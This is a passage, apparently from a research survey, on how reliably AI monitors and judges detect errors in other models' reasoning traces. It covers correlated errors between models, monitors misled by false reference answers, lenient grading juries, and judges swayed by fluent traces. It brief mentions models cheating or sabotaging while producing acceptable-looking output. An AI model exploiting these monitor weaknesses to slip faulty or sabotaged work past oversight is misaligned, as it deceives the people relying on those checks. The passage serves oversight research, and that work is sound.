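Here ρ is the correlation between their errors. With both error rates at 0.3, the chance that both are wrong is 0.09 + 0.21ρ. If c is the chance that they give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, the reader's sensitivity is 1 − c(0.3 + 0.7ρ). Its specificity is 0.7 + 0.3ρ.

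*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured c by comparing the wrong answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 60% of the time on one leaderboard (random choice would give 33%) and 42% on the other (random choice would give 13%). *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found a rate of 87% on questions about Colombian law. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found average values for ρ of 0.38 and 0.46 on two sets of questions, and the table uses 0.4.

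| Case | ρ | c | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors, wrong answers never coincide | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.85 |
| Wrong answers coincide 42% of the time | 0.4 | 0.42 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Wrong answers coincide 60% of the time | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.74 |
| Wrong answers coincide 87% of the time | 0.4 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
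| Always the same answer | 1 | 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The middle rows combine figures from different models and questions, so they give only a rough idea of the loss. They also show that errors on the same questions do harm only when the wrong answers match. If the two models were always wrong on the same questions but never gave the same wrong answer, the reader would catch every error and raise no false alarms. On yes-or-no questions, though, two wrong answers are always the same, so even independent errors would give a balanced accuracy of only 0.7.

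Better models do not automatically solve this problem. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models agreed more often on wrong answers, even when their companies and architectures differed. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend with a measure that adjusts for accuracy. Some of this agreement may come from mistakes in the answer keys, since two good models would both give the true answer and be marked wrong. A more accurate reader also makes fewer mistakes to share, so its overall performance can still improve.

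Similarity also affects judges that assess an answer directly. Goel and colleagues had models grade free-text answers without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of a much smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's. On multiple-choice versions of the same questions, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. All nine judges gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

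Choosing a reader from another developer may not help much. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open models, using probes on their activations to determine which claims each model accepted. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of probe, that share rose slightly. The models' individual error rates varied so much between pairs that they affected the share more than family did.

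More readers don't necessarily help either. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) gave nine models from seven families questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, which makes them equivalent to about 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have all been wrong together. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people, so some of these "errors" may be reasonable disagreements. Reasonable disagreement is a less likely explanation in mathematics, where Chen found 17 problems out of 330 that all 67 models got wrong.

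Gorbett and colleagues propose a partial test that needs no answer key. Both models are given a claim and its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, their answers are consistent, and the test can't distinguish them from two models that accept only the true one.

### When checking is easier than solving

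The re-solving example may make checking seem too hard, because readers can often check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike treats this as a general principle for oversight. People are bad at finding bugs in a large program, but if a model points out a possible bug, they can judge much more easily whether it is real.

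Checking an answer is easier than finding one when most of the work of solving is search. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a checker can build a solver by testing one candidate after another, so the difference between the two is the computation that search takes. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives an extreme example, in which someone multiplies two 1,000-digit primes. Recovering the primes from the product is practically impossible, but checking a proposed pair takes a split second.

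A model can learn to check answers to a problem without learning to solve it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) trained small models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. The models learned to tell valid routes from invalid ones but did not learn to produce valid routes.

Checking a solution is not always easier than finding one. In computer science, P is the class of problems that are quick to solve, and NP is the class of problems whose solutions are quick to check. If P ≠ NP, some problems are quick to check but slow to solve. This wouldn't show that checking is easier in general, because NP includes only problems whose solutions are quick to check. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* gives several counterexamples. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers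 takes about as much work as adding them. Checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it, and a new diet takes a moment to propose but years to test. The essay adds that an answer key or a good set of tests can make checking easy, but someone has to produce these beforehand.

Solving can also be easier than checking when there are many right answers. As *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out, a solver needs to find only one of them, while a checker has to judge whatever answer it receives. For instance, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will. An overseer could reject any program that doesn't obviously stop, and ask the model for a simpler one. This works if the task has an easily checked answer that the model can find.

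Some questions don't offer such a choice of answers. The right answer to whether 8,053 is prime is "yes", but no single multiplication confirms it. The elementary check is to show that none of the 24 primes up to 89 divides it. A trace can list all 24 divisions, and the reader can do each of them, but if one is missing, the rest don't prove that 8,053 is prime.

*Agent-Guided Process Verification for Mathematical Self-Correction* (2026) describes a wrong answer that passed verification. The problem asked for every remainder that a certain formula can leave on division by 32 when n is a positive whole number. A model found seven. The system then tried n = 1 to 50 and added four more. In the next round, the verifier tried the same range, found the same 11 remainders and accepted the answer. But n = 51 gives a remainder that was not on the list, and the full list has 16. Each calculation was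 right, but nobody had shown that checking 50 values was enough.

Checking a remembered fact without a source is also difficult, because the checker may only be able to try to remember it too. *The Future of Facts* (2026) reports that an earlier study found no advantage for checking over answering on a set of factual questions, but it disputes that this is true of facts in general. Checking a reasoning step can also be as hard as finding it. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers a verifier that approves exactly one next step at each point. If there are few possible steps, a solver can try each one and keep the one the verifier approves, so an efficient verifier of this kind can be used to build an efficient solver.

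Experiments with language models give the principle only qualified support. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), three models wrote solutions to very hard mathematics problems and then checked their own steps. They consistently judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would score the same on both measures, so the result shows that the models did better than approving everything, not that they could reliably find their errors.

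*Verification Beats Voting, If the Verifier Is Stronger* (Agrawal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) compared self-checking with checking by a stronger model. Small models answered each maths or science problem four times. When their answers differed, a checker compared the solutions and could overrule the most common answer. The stronger model raised accuracy by 3.5 to 5.9 points on three benchmarks. When the small models did the checking, with the same prompt, solutions and decision rule, they lowered their own accuracy by 2.2 to 3.3 points, largely because they far too often called their own solutions sound. If checking had been much easier than solving, the small models should have gained from it. The stronger model may have done better partly because it could solve the problems itself.

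Leike's example depends on the same distinction as the two prime-number questions. If a model reports a bug and explains how to trigger it, a person can check the report by following those steps. No single test can confirm a report that there are no bugs, because that claim covers every line of the program and every possible input.

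## How well do monitors judge correctness when they read the trace?

In the most detailed test so far, *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 237 worked solutions to hard physics problems and asked each model whether a solution contained an error and, if so, in which step the error first appeared.

The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of 2,500 questions that frontier models still often get wrong. The researchers removed questions that had images, tested only recall or had more than one defensible answer, which left 79. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each attempted every problem once, and 65% of their final answers were right.

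The models wrote these solutions on request, in numbered steps with one operation in each. This makes the solutions tidier than raw reasoning and probably easier for the monitors to judge. However, raw reasoning may contain expressions of doubt that would have helped the monitors.

### How the researchers labelled the solutions

Each solution needed two labels, one for whether the final answer was right and one for the first false step. A step counted as false if it contained a false claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's own earlier reasoning. Skipping a derivation or trying an approach and dropping it did not count. A false claim made while trying a dropped approach did count, even if the model later corrected it.

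Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 debated all 237 over several rounds. The lead author then combined the two sets of labels and settled disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

The physicists and the models agreed on whether the final answer was right in 95.6% of the solutions that both had labelled, and on whether there was an error anywhere in 79.3%. When both named a first false step, they named the same one only 51.4% of the time, compared with 15.1% expected by chance. So even with the reference answer available, locating an error was much harder than marking the final answer.

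In the final labels, 130 solutions were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but contained a false step.

### Reading without a reference answer

In the basic test, each monitor received the problem and the whole solution, but no reference answer, and had to flag any solution with a false step.

| Monitor | Sensitivity | Specificity | Balanced accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
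| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.972 | 0.078 | 0.525 | 0.473 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.676 | 0.380 | 0.528 | 0.514 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.343 | 0.736 | 0.540 | 0.536 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.648 | 0.543 | 0.595 | 0.570 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.426 | 0.837 | 0.632 | 0.642 |
| Kimi K3 | 0.389 | 0.899 | 0.644 | 0.702 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.769 | 0.822 | 0.795 | 0.816 |
| Fable 5 | 0.726 | 0.961 | 0.844 | 0.901 |
| Average | 0.619 | 0.655 | 0.637 | 0.644 |

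The average balanced accuracy of 0.637 is clearly above chance but describes none of these monitors well. The first three were close to guessing. DeepSeek V4 Flash had the highest sensitivity, but only because it flagged 94.5% of the solutions, and its AUC was slightly worse than chance. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5 did much better than the rest. Yeadon and colleagues give a 95% interval of 0.605 to 0.666 for the average, but this accounts only for variation in the choice of problems. A different choice of eight monitors could easily move the average outside that range.

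Kimi K3's score may understate what it can do, because the researchers limited its thinking to save money.

The monitors were looking for false steps, so these scores measure how well they judged validity. The published figures imply that the average monitor flagged about 65% of the solutions with wrong answers, 52% of those with a right answer but a false step, and 35% of the sound ones. If we count each flag as a judgment that the final answer is wrong, the average balanced accuracy is about 0.64, almost the same as for validity.

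The monitors found it harder to locate an error than to detect that there was one. On average, they correctly identified the first false step in 26.1% of the faulty solutions. They named a later step in 20.9% and an earlier step in 14.7%, and did not flag the other 38.3%. Monitors that raised the same number of flags but chose the step at random would have identified the first false step in about 8%.

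Some of these misses may be due to ambiguous labels, since either of two adjacent steps could arguably be the first false one. But accepting a neighbouring step as correct made no difference once the researchers adjusted for the higher chance of guessing right. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all picked the same step, the monitors found it only 38.2% of the time.

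The monitors did slightly worse when they had to judge a solution as it unfolded. The researchers showed them one step at a time, with later steps hidden, and counted a solution as flagged if the monitor objected to any step. Average balanced accuracy fell to 0.614 and exact localisation to 19.6%. A monitor meant to stop a model before it acts has to work in roughly this way. The comparison is imperfect because a monitor that judges every step separately has more chances to raise a false alarm.

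### What a reference answer changes

Many evaluations give the monitor a reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues tested the effect of this using two prompts that included the answer. In one, they described it as an unverified proposal that might be wrong. In the other, they described it as known to be correct and warned that a solution can reach the correct answer and still contain a false step.

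The monitors' average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 to 0.712 with the unverified answer and to 0.796 with the certified one. Nearly all of the extra errors they caught were in solutions with wrong answers.

| | No reference answer | Certified reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged: wrong answer | about 65% | about 95% |
| Share flagged: right answer, false step | about 52% | about 44% |
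| First false step named correctly (all faulty solutions) | 26% | 38% |

The fall in the second row is not statistically significant, because the 95% interval runs from a drop of 19.6 points to a gain of 3.0. The study found no evidence that the answer helped with these solutions, but it also did not show that the answer did harm.

The difference arises because a solution that ends in 18 when the reference answer is 12 must contain an error, so the monitor can flag the solution without reading it. If both answers are 12, comparing them doesn't help the monitor find a false step. Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance without the reference answer, but with it flagged 96.2% of the wrong-answer solutions, compared with 98.8% for Fable 5.

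A useful baseline is a rule that ignores the reasoning and flags a solution only if its final answer differs from the reference. This rule catches all 83 solutions with wrong answers but none of the 24 faulty solutions with correct answers, so its sensitivity is 83/107, or 0.776. It never flags a sound solution, so its specificity is 1 and its balanced accuracy is 0.888. Although the rule can't identify false steps, it scores well above the monitors, which averaged 0.796 when given the same reference answer.

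Among solutions with correct answers, where the rule is useless, the monitors' balanced accuracy averaged 0.586 without the reference answer and 0.597 with it. When they had the reference answer, they flagged fewer sound solutions but also passed more faulty ones.

The same thing happened when the monitors gave a verdict before seeing the certified answer. Once they saw it, they flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions that they had originally passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer solutions with a false step. They also withdrew more of their flags than monitors that were only given a chance to reconsider. The share withdrawn was 41 percentage points higher on sound solutions, where withdrawing was right, and 19 points higher on right-answer solutions with a false step, where it was wrong.

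Seeing the answer second did improve exact localisation, which reached 41.8%, the best result in the study. When the monitors had the answer from the start, many of their additional flags came after the first false step, perhaps because they were working backwards from the wrong result.

### When the reference answer is wrong

Those comparisons involve different solutions, and errors in right-answer solutions might be harder to spot for some other reason. To rule this out, Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions the same and changed only the reference answer. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and presented each solution's wrong answer to seven of the eight monitors as the one known to be correct.

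When monitors were given a false reference answer, the share of solutions they flagged was 65.9 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. The monitors therefore caught fewer errors with a false answer than with none.

A false reference answer even caused monitors to miss errors they could find without one. In 177 cases, a monitor with no reference answer had identified the exact step containing the error. The same monitor passed the solution in only two of those cases when given the true answer, but in 98 when given the false one.

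Stronger monitors were no more resistant to a false reference answer. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of these solutions without a reference answer but only 19.2% with the false one. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% and 26.8%, respectively. When given the false answer, these two monitors, the best of those tested, caught fewer errors than any other monitor did without a reference answer.

The reverse test used 50 sound solutions, each paired with a wrong answer that another model had given to the same problem. The flagging rate rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor marked the error in a middle step rather than the conclusion. These steps were labeled sound, so the monitors had apparently rejected correct physics because of the wrong answer paired with it.

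It is reasonable for a monitor to give weight to a certified answer, since using a reliable answer key will usually improve its judgments. In this dataset, every solution with a wrong answer contained a false step, compared with 16% of those with a right answer. But people reading the monitor's score can mistakenly think it checked the argument when it only compared two answers.

Wrong answer keys also occur in real benchmarks. While preparing the dataset, the researchers examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam and judged the official answer to be incorrect or unphysical in 16 of them. They corrected the answers before running the monitors, which affected 14 of the 79 problems in the study. Without this correction, a model would have been marked right for repeating one of the key's mistakes and wrong for getting the physics right. A monitor with the same key would probably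 have approved the mistaken reasoning. The questions were hand-picked from one subject, so 16 out of 99 is not an estimate of the error rate for the whole exam.

### Right answers with false steps

The 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step are the most interesting cases for oversight, because the output of a model that cheats on a task or sabotages it may also look acceptable. Only how the model produced that output would show the problem. But most of these 24 solutions have much milder faults than cheating or sabotage.

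| Where the false step was | Solutions | Flagged without a reference answer | Flagged with a certified answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| In an abandoned attempt, or later repaired | 8 | 45% | 36% |
| In a side remark the answer did not need | 7 | 45% | 38% |
| In a calculation, but without effect on the result | 7 | 57% | 55% |
| In the argument for the answer | 2 | 88% | 56% |

In one example from the third group, a model put the same wrong factor, 2/n, into two parts of a calculation. The factor squared to one when the model combined the parts, so the error didn't change the result.

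Only two solutions reached the right answer without a valid argument for it. Part of one problem was to determine whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when a mute is placed on its bridge. The model's argument was that the amplitude falls, and its answer of "down" was correct only because the added mass also lowers the frequency. In the other problem, a model had to count how many values in a series lie below 14. It wrongly inferred that the values come in identical pairs. Two of them, about 11.79 and 11.85, are different, but both are below 14, so the count was still right.

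When the monitors had no reference answer, they caught these two solutions more often than the others. This is encouraging, but two solutions are far too few to support a conclusion, and Yeadon and colleagues do not draw one.

The labels are also weakest here. The lead author settled 16 of the 24, compared with 42 of all 237. The people and models who labelled the solutions could see the reference answer and, like the monitors, may have missed subtle errors in solutions that reached the correct answer. If so, some of the 130 solutions labelled "sound" contain errors, and some of the monitors' apparent false alarms were correct.

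Such solutions may be more common on other kinds of work, as they were on the hardest school-maths problems that Puduppully and colleagues tested.

### Judging an analysis of code

The security experiment by Li and colleagues tested monitors on answers that are harder to compare with a key than short physics answers. Three open reasoning models examined pieces of code and had to determine whether each contained a vulnerability, what type it was and whether an attacker could exploit it.

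The monitor was a jury of three OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-4.1. Each model received the code, the trace, the final answer and a reference answer, and judged each of the three points. A majority vote settled each point, and a fixed rule turned the results into an overall grade of correct, partially correct or incorrect. The researchers chose the jury's worked examples from 30 cases and tested the jury on 59 others.

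The jury gave analyses by DeepSeek-14B, the main model in the study, the same grade as the human reviewer 42% of the time. Grading every analysis "correct" would have matched the reviewer 53% of the time. The jury also did worse than this baseline for the other two models. Its main fault was leniency. Of the three models' 34 analyses that human reviewers graded incorrect, the jury graded 30 correct or partially correct.

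One analysis the jury wrongly accepted was the claim about null characters, which a reader could have refuted by counting bytes. For text of length n, the program reserved 2n + 1 bytes, then wrote two copies of the text and one end marker, which fit exactly unless the text is so long that the size calculation overflows.

The jury agreed with the human grades somewhat more than chance would produce, with a Cohen's kappa between 0.16 and 0.29 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). When the researchers merged "partially correct" and "incorrect" into one grade, the jury scored slightly above the baseline for all three models, but not by a statistically significant margin. Stricter instructions, which required the jurors to quote code in support of each condition for a vulnerability, had the opposite fault and led them to grade almost nothing correct. The instructions apparently changed how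 readily the jury graded an analysis correct without making it much better at telling good analyses from bad ones.

The human grades are also an uncertain standard. A second expert graded DeepSeek-14B's analyses from the same material, and the two experts agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.56. This disagreement limits how well any monitor could have scored, but it doesn't explain the jury's result. The jury's agreement with either expert was only about 0.15, and the jury also fell below the baseline when Li and colleagues scored it against the second expert's grades.

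People seem to find traces hard to check for other reasons too. In interviews for *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), a study of how users diagnose errors in reasoning, participants said that traces were too long and repetitive, and that they lost track when a model corrected itself or jumped ahead. To decide whether a step was right, they searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

### Choosing between traces, and reading summaries

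*Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence* (2026) tested how well models judge correctness when they compare two traces, which might be easier than assessing one. It used cases in which a small model, Qwen3-8B, favoured one answer partway through its reasoning and a different one at the end. A panel of three other models read both traces in full and chose between them. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about long stories, the panel picked the right answer 47.1% of the time when exactly one of the two was right.

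The panel almost always chose the later answer. It did so in 93.8% of the cases where only the later answer was right, and it chose the earlier answer in 5.6% of the cases where only the earlier answer was right. These figures imply that always taking the later answer would also have scored about 47%, so the panel's reading of the traces added almost nothing to its accuracy.

Users of commercial models often see only a summary of the reasoning. According to Yeadon and colleagues, *How Much Does a Reasoning Summary Reveal?* (Algaba, Carlon and colleagues, 2026) found that how much summaries and traces help a reader predict correctness depends heavily on how strong the reader is and whether it can see the original prompt.

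Yeadon and colleagues point out that a monitor asked to predict correctness across many different questions could score above chance without judging the reasoning. Models get hard questions wrong more often, so the monitor could just mark answers to hard-looking questions as wrong. To avoid relying on such scores, they kept each solution fixed in their main test and changed only the reference answer.

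A summary that describes caution or checking does not guarantee verifiable references, according to *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026). The study had GPT-5.5 supply references for 1,000 papers at two levels of reasoning effort. At high effort, more of the references checked out, and the summaries were longer and scored higher on all four features the study measured. But the study scored whole summaries and not the reasoning behind each reference, so it can't show whether a careful-sounding summary made any particular reference more likely to be real.

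### How many flags would be right in practice

Nearly half of the physics solutions contained a false step. In ordinary use, errors would probably be much rarer, so a larger share of a monitor's flags would be false alarms.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 solutions are faulty. A monitor with the average sensitivity in the physics study, 0.619, catches 31 of them. Its specificity is 0.655, so it also flags 328 of the 950 sound solutions, and about 9% of its 359 flags are correct. Fable 5, with a sensitivity of 0.726 and a specificity of 0.961, catches 36 faulty solutions and flags 37 sound ones, so about half of its flags are correct.

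| Share of solutions with an error | Average monitor: flags that are right | Fable 5: flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 45% (as in the study) | 60% | 94% |
| 5% | 9% | 49% |
| 1% | 2% | 16% |

When 5% of solutions are faulty, the average monitor passes 641 solutions, of which 19 (3%) are still faulty. Fable 5 lowers that share to about 1.5%. Whether using a monitor is worthwhile depends on how much work it takes to follow up a flag. An organisation with enough experts might find it well worth checking Fable 5's 73 flags to find 36 errors, but probably not the average monitor's 359 flags to find 31.

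Fable 5's figure is also less certain than it looks, because it raised only about five false alarms on the sound solutions in the study. In a sample of that size, five false alarms are compatible with a true false-alarm rate of either 2% or 8%. If 5% of solutions contained errors, about two thirds of its flags would be right at the 2% rate, but only about a third at the 8% rate. The calculation also assumes that the monitor performs equally well when errors are rare, but the errors that remain in a more reliable model's work may be harder to spot.

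### What the strongest monitor's result means

A monitor can sometimes judge correctness from a trace. Fable 5 caught nearly three quarters of the faulty solutions and flagged few correct ones as faulty, on problems that frontier models got wrong about a third of the time.

Fable 5 was still less reliable at judging whether a solution was correct than a reader would be at finding the model's decision in the same trace. The researchers could extract a usable final answer from 82 of the 83 wrong-answer solutions, which is unsurprising because they had told the models to put it in a box. For 78 of these solutions, they report Fable 5's verdicts both when it was given no answer and when it was given a false one. It flagged 65 of the 78 when given no answer. It caught at most half of the 24 solutions with a right answer and a false step. The gap between finding the decision and judging its correctness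 was modest for Fable 5 on wrong answers. It was almost as large as possible for the weakest monitors, which could presumably read the boxed answer just as well.

The result also doesn't show how much of Fable 5's success came from reading the trace. All the monitors could see the problem, so a strong one could have solved it and compared answers. To find out whether the steps helped, a test would have to give monitors the problem and the final answer without the steps, and none of the tests did this.

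Fable 5's score may be slightly too high. Claude Opus 4.8, from the same company, took part in the debate that produced some of the labels, and if the two models tend to make the same mistakes, some of Fable 5's mistakes would be counted as correct. The researchers also accidentally consulted Fable 5 on about three disputed solutions. They found no sign that monitors favoured or penalised solutions from their own model family, but with so few solutions they could have detected only a large effect.

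A monitor is most useful when it is at least as strong as the model whose trace it reads. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) tested the opposite case by giving weaker models part of a stronger model's trace and having them finish the problem. Traces from the best-performing models were among the least useful to weaker models. Continuing a trace is a different task from judging it, but a model that can't build on an argument is unlikely to be good at finding its flaws.

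Li and colleagues expect that GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5.5, both released after they ran their experiments, would do better than their jury. They also say future monitors may match or exceed human experts on tasks like analysing code. Agreement with human graders would then no longer be a good measure of a monitor, because some of the disagreements would be the graders' mistakes. They suggest testing such a monitor against something other than opinion, for example by running the attack that a security analysis describes to see whether it works.

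## Does seeing the reasoning help a judge or mislead it?

A judge that sees the reasoning behind an answer might use it to check the answer, or might simply be persuaded by it. The physics tests by Yeadon and colleagues could not separate these two effects, because every monitor saw the steps. In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) had ten language models judge the same answers with and without the reasoning that led to them. The weaker judges mostly accepted more answers when they saw the reasoning, whether the answers were right or wrong.

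The researchers took 500 questions from each of four sets, two factual and two mathematical. The judges had no reference answer and could reply only "certain" if they were sure the answer was correct, or "uncertain" if not. "Uncertain" counted as a rejection, although it might only mean that the judge didn't know. The judges couldn't work through the problem before replying, so the results may understate what current reasoning models can do.

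### Factual questions

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, correctly answered 23.2% of the questions from Natural Questions, a set of simple factual questions. When it judged these answers itself, it passed 57.8% of them without the reasoning and 88.0% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was stricter when it saw the reasoning. Its pass rate fell from 43.0% to 18.8%, and the share of its verdicts that were right rose from 75.8% to 84.0%.

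That rise overstates the improvement. A judge that rejected every answer in this set would be right 76.8% of the time, so a judge can easily score well by becoming stricter. The paper's "overconfidence" figures are also easy to misread, because they give wrongly accepted answers as a share of all answers. For Qwen3-8B, the figure rises from 38.2% to 65.8% when the judge sees the reasoning. Dividing both figures by the 76.8% of answers that were wrong shows that it accepted about 50% of wrong answers without the reasoning and 86% with it. The table converts the figures for five judges in this way.

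| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, without → with reasoning | Right answers rejected, without → with reasoning | Balanced accuracy, without → with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50% → 86% | 16% → 4% | 0.67 → 0.55 |
| GLM-4-Z1-32B | 19% → 57% | 25% → 15% | 0.78 → 0.64 |
| GPT-4o | 30% → 29% | 11% → 17% | 0.79 → 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45% → 23% | 9% → 25% | 0.73 → 0.76 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29% → 8% | 9% → 44% | 0.81 → 0.74 |

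When Claude saw the reasoning, it accepted 29 of the 384 wrong answers instead of 110, but it rejected 51 of the 116 right answers instead of 11. That might be better where accepting a wrong answer could do serious harm. But Claude's balanced accuracy, which gives the two error rates equal weight, was higher without the reasoning. Of these five judges, only DeepSeek-V3.1 had higher balanced accuracy with the reasoning, and only slightly.

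GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 also became stricter on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. GPT-4o's balanced accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.73, and DeepSeek-V3.1's fell from 0.73 to 0.62. The paper's HotpotQA figures for Claude can't be right, because shares that should total 100% add up to far more.

Tu and colleagues suggest that a trace can mislead a weak judge because it stays coherent after an early mistake. One question was about the identity of the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video. The trace began by placing the song on the wrong album, then gave a plausible story about the wrong woman.

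Whether a model judged the reasoning as its own or as a separate reader made little difference to its verdicts. In a separate test, Qwen3-8B passed 61.4% of its answers when it judged them immediately after writing them, and 61.7% when it judged them as a separate reader that was shown the reasoning.

### Reasoning from a stronger model

The strong judges were much less sceptical when DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote the answers and reasoning. It got 46.4% of the Natural Questions right. Without the reasoning, Claude accepted 12% of its wrong answers and GPT-4o accepted 17%. With the reasoning, they accepted 63% and 87%. Claude's balanced accuracy fell from 0.90 to 0.57, which is close to guessing. DeepSeek-V3.1 was no better at judging its own answers, accepting 18% of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 94% with it.

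The answers were the same in both conditions, so the traces must have caused the change. Tu and colleagues think DeepSeek's traces were plausible and well structured even when the answers were wrong, but they didn't test this explanation. Whatever the cause, a judge that is sceptical of one model's traces may still be easily misled by another's.

### When nearly every answer is right

Showing weak judges the reasoning raises their accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but this may be largely because they then pass almost every answer. Qwen3-8B's verdicts on its own answers were right 75.2% of the time without the reasoning and 94.6% with it. With the reasoning, it passed 99.0% of the answers. Since 94.0% of the answers were correct, a judge that passed all of them would have scored almost as well.

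Only 30 of the 500 answers were wrong. Qwen3-8B accepted 12 of the wrong ones without the reasoning and 26 with it. Its score still rose, because it rejected 112 right answers without the reasoning and only one with it. Showing the judge the reasoning is useful if the aim is to avoid rejecting right answers, but it makes the judge worse at catching wrong ones.

Tu and colleagues also tested judges on 70 right and 70 wrong answers to harder problems from MATH-500, so a judge that accepted every answer would score 50%. Seeing the reasoning lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 67.9% to 57.9%. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 95.7% to 90.0%, as it accepted six wrong answers instead of one and rejected eight right answers instead of five. Llama3-8B, one of the weakest judges in the study, improved from 52.9% to 63.6%. So seeing the reasoning doesn't always help strong judges or hurt weak ones.

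The clearest benefit for a strong judge was also in mathematics. When DeepSeek-V3.1 answered the GSM8K problems, Claude rejected 43% of the right answers without seeing the reasoning and 12% after seeing it. Claude also accepted six of the 22 wrong answers instead of three, but its balanced accuracy still rose from about 0.72 to 0.81. Claude could check the arithmetic by reading the reasoning, which it couldn't do with a fact about a music video. The gain is uncertain because there were only 22 wrong answers, and GPT-4o got worse on the same material.

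### Fluency and factuality

To find out what the judges were responding to, Tu and colleagues altered the traces and left the answers unchanged. They used a different set of questions from the Natural Questions dataset, and Qwen3-8B answered 44.8% of them correctly.

The fluency experiment inserted four true but irrelevant sentences into each trace, such as a statement that the Earth orbits the Sun every 365 days. The factuality experiment then made some of those sentences false, for example by changing 365 days to 100. The table shows the share of answers each judge passed when the sentences came at the start of the trace.

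| Judge | Answer only | Original trace | Four true, irrelevant sentences | Two of the four made false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 63.0% | 91.0% | 61.0% | 51.4% |
| Llama3-8B | 74.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 88.6% |
| GPT-4o | 50.6% | 48.6% | 18.4% | 8.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45.2% | 24.4% | 1.0% | 0.0% |

For Qwen3-8B, the irrelevant sentences cancelled the whole effect of the reasoning. They had less effect when placed at the end of the trace, with Qwen3-8B still passing 86.0% of answers and GPT-4o passing 39.2%. False sentences usually lowered the pass rate further, but adding more of them did not consistently lower it more.

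A lower pass rate doesn't mean better judgment. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed only 1.0% of answers after the true sentences were added to the traces, although 44.8% were right, so it must have rejected at least 98% of the right ones. By the same reasoning, GPT-4o rejected at least 59% of them. The added sentences, true or false, were irrelevant to the answers. Both judges were reacting to the quality of the trace, which in this case was a poor guide to whether the answer was right.

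The experiment also tests something slightly different from fluency in the usual sense, because each inserted sentence was fluent but interrupted the argument. A person who found a remark about the boiling point of water in an argument about a pop song might also wonder whether the writer was reliable.

### Do better models write more helpful traces?

If weaker judges are to oversee stronger models, it matters whether stronger models write traces that weaker ones can use. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, which had weak models finish problems from part of a stronger model's trace, measures this with what it calls transfer utility. The researchers gave the weak models longer and longer parts of each trace, using only traces that reached the right answer. First-order transfer utility is the weak model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points:

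FOTU = (1/|X|) × Σ μ(x)

Here X is the set of cut-off points (2%, 4% and so on up to 100% of the trace), and μ(x) is the share of problems the weak model gets right after seeing the first x%. For example, with only five cut-off points, at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100%, a trace would score 3/5, or 0.6, if the weak model failed at the first two and succeeded at the last three. If the weak model succeeded only after seeing the whole trace, the score would be 0.2.

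A trace could get a high score by revealing the answer at the start. A second measure therefore looks at where in each trace the weak model first succeeds, and tracks how evenly those points are spread along the traces. The researchers also recalculated the scores using only the text before the answer first appeared, and the ranking of models stayed much the same.

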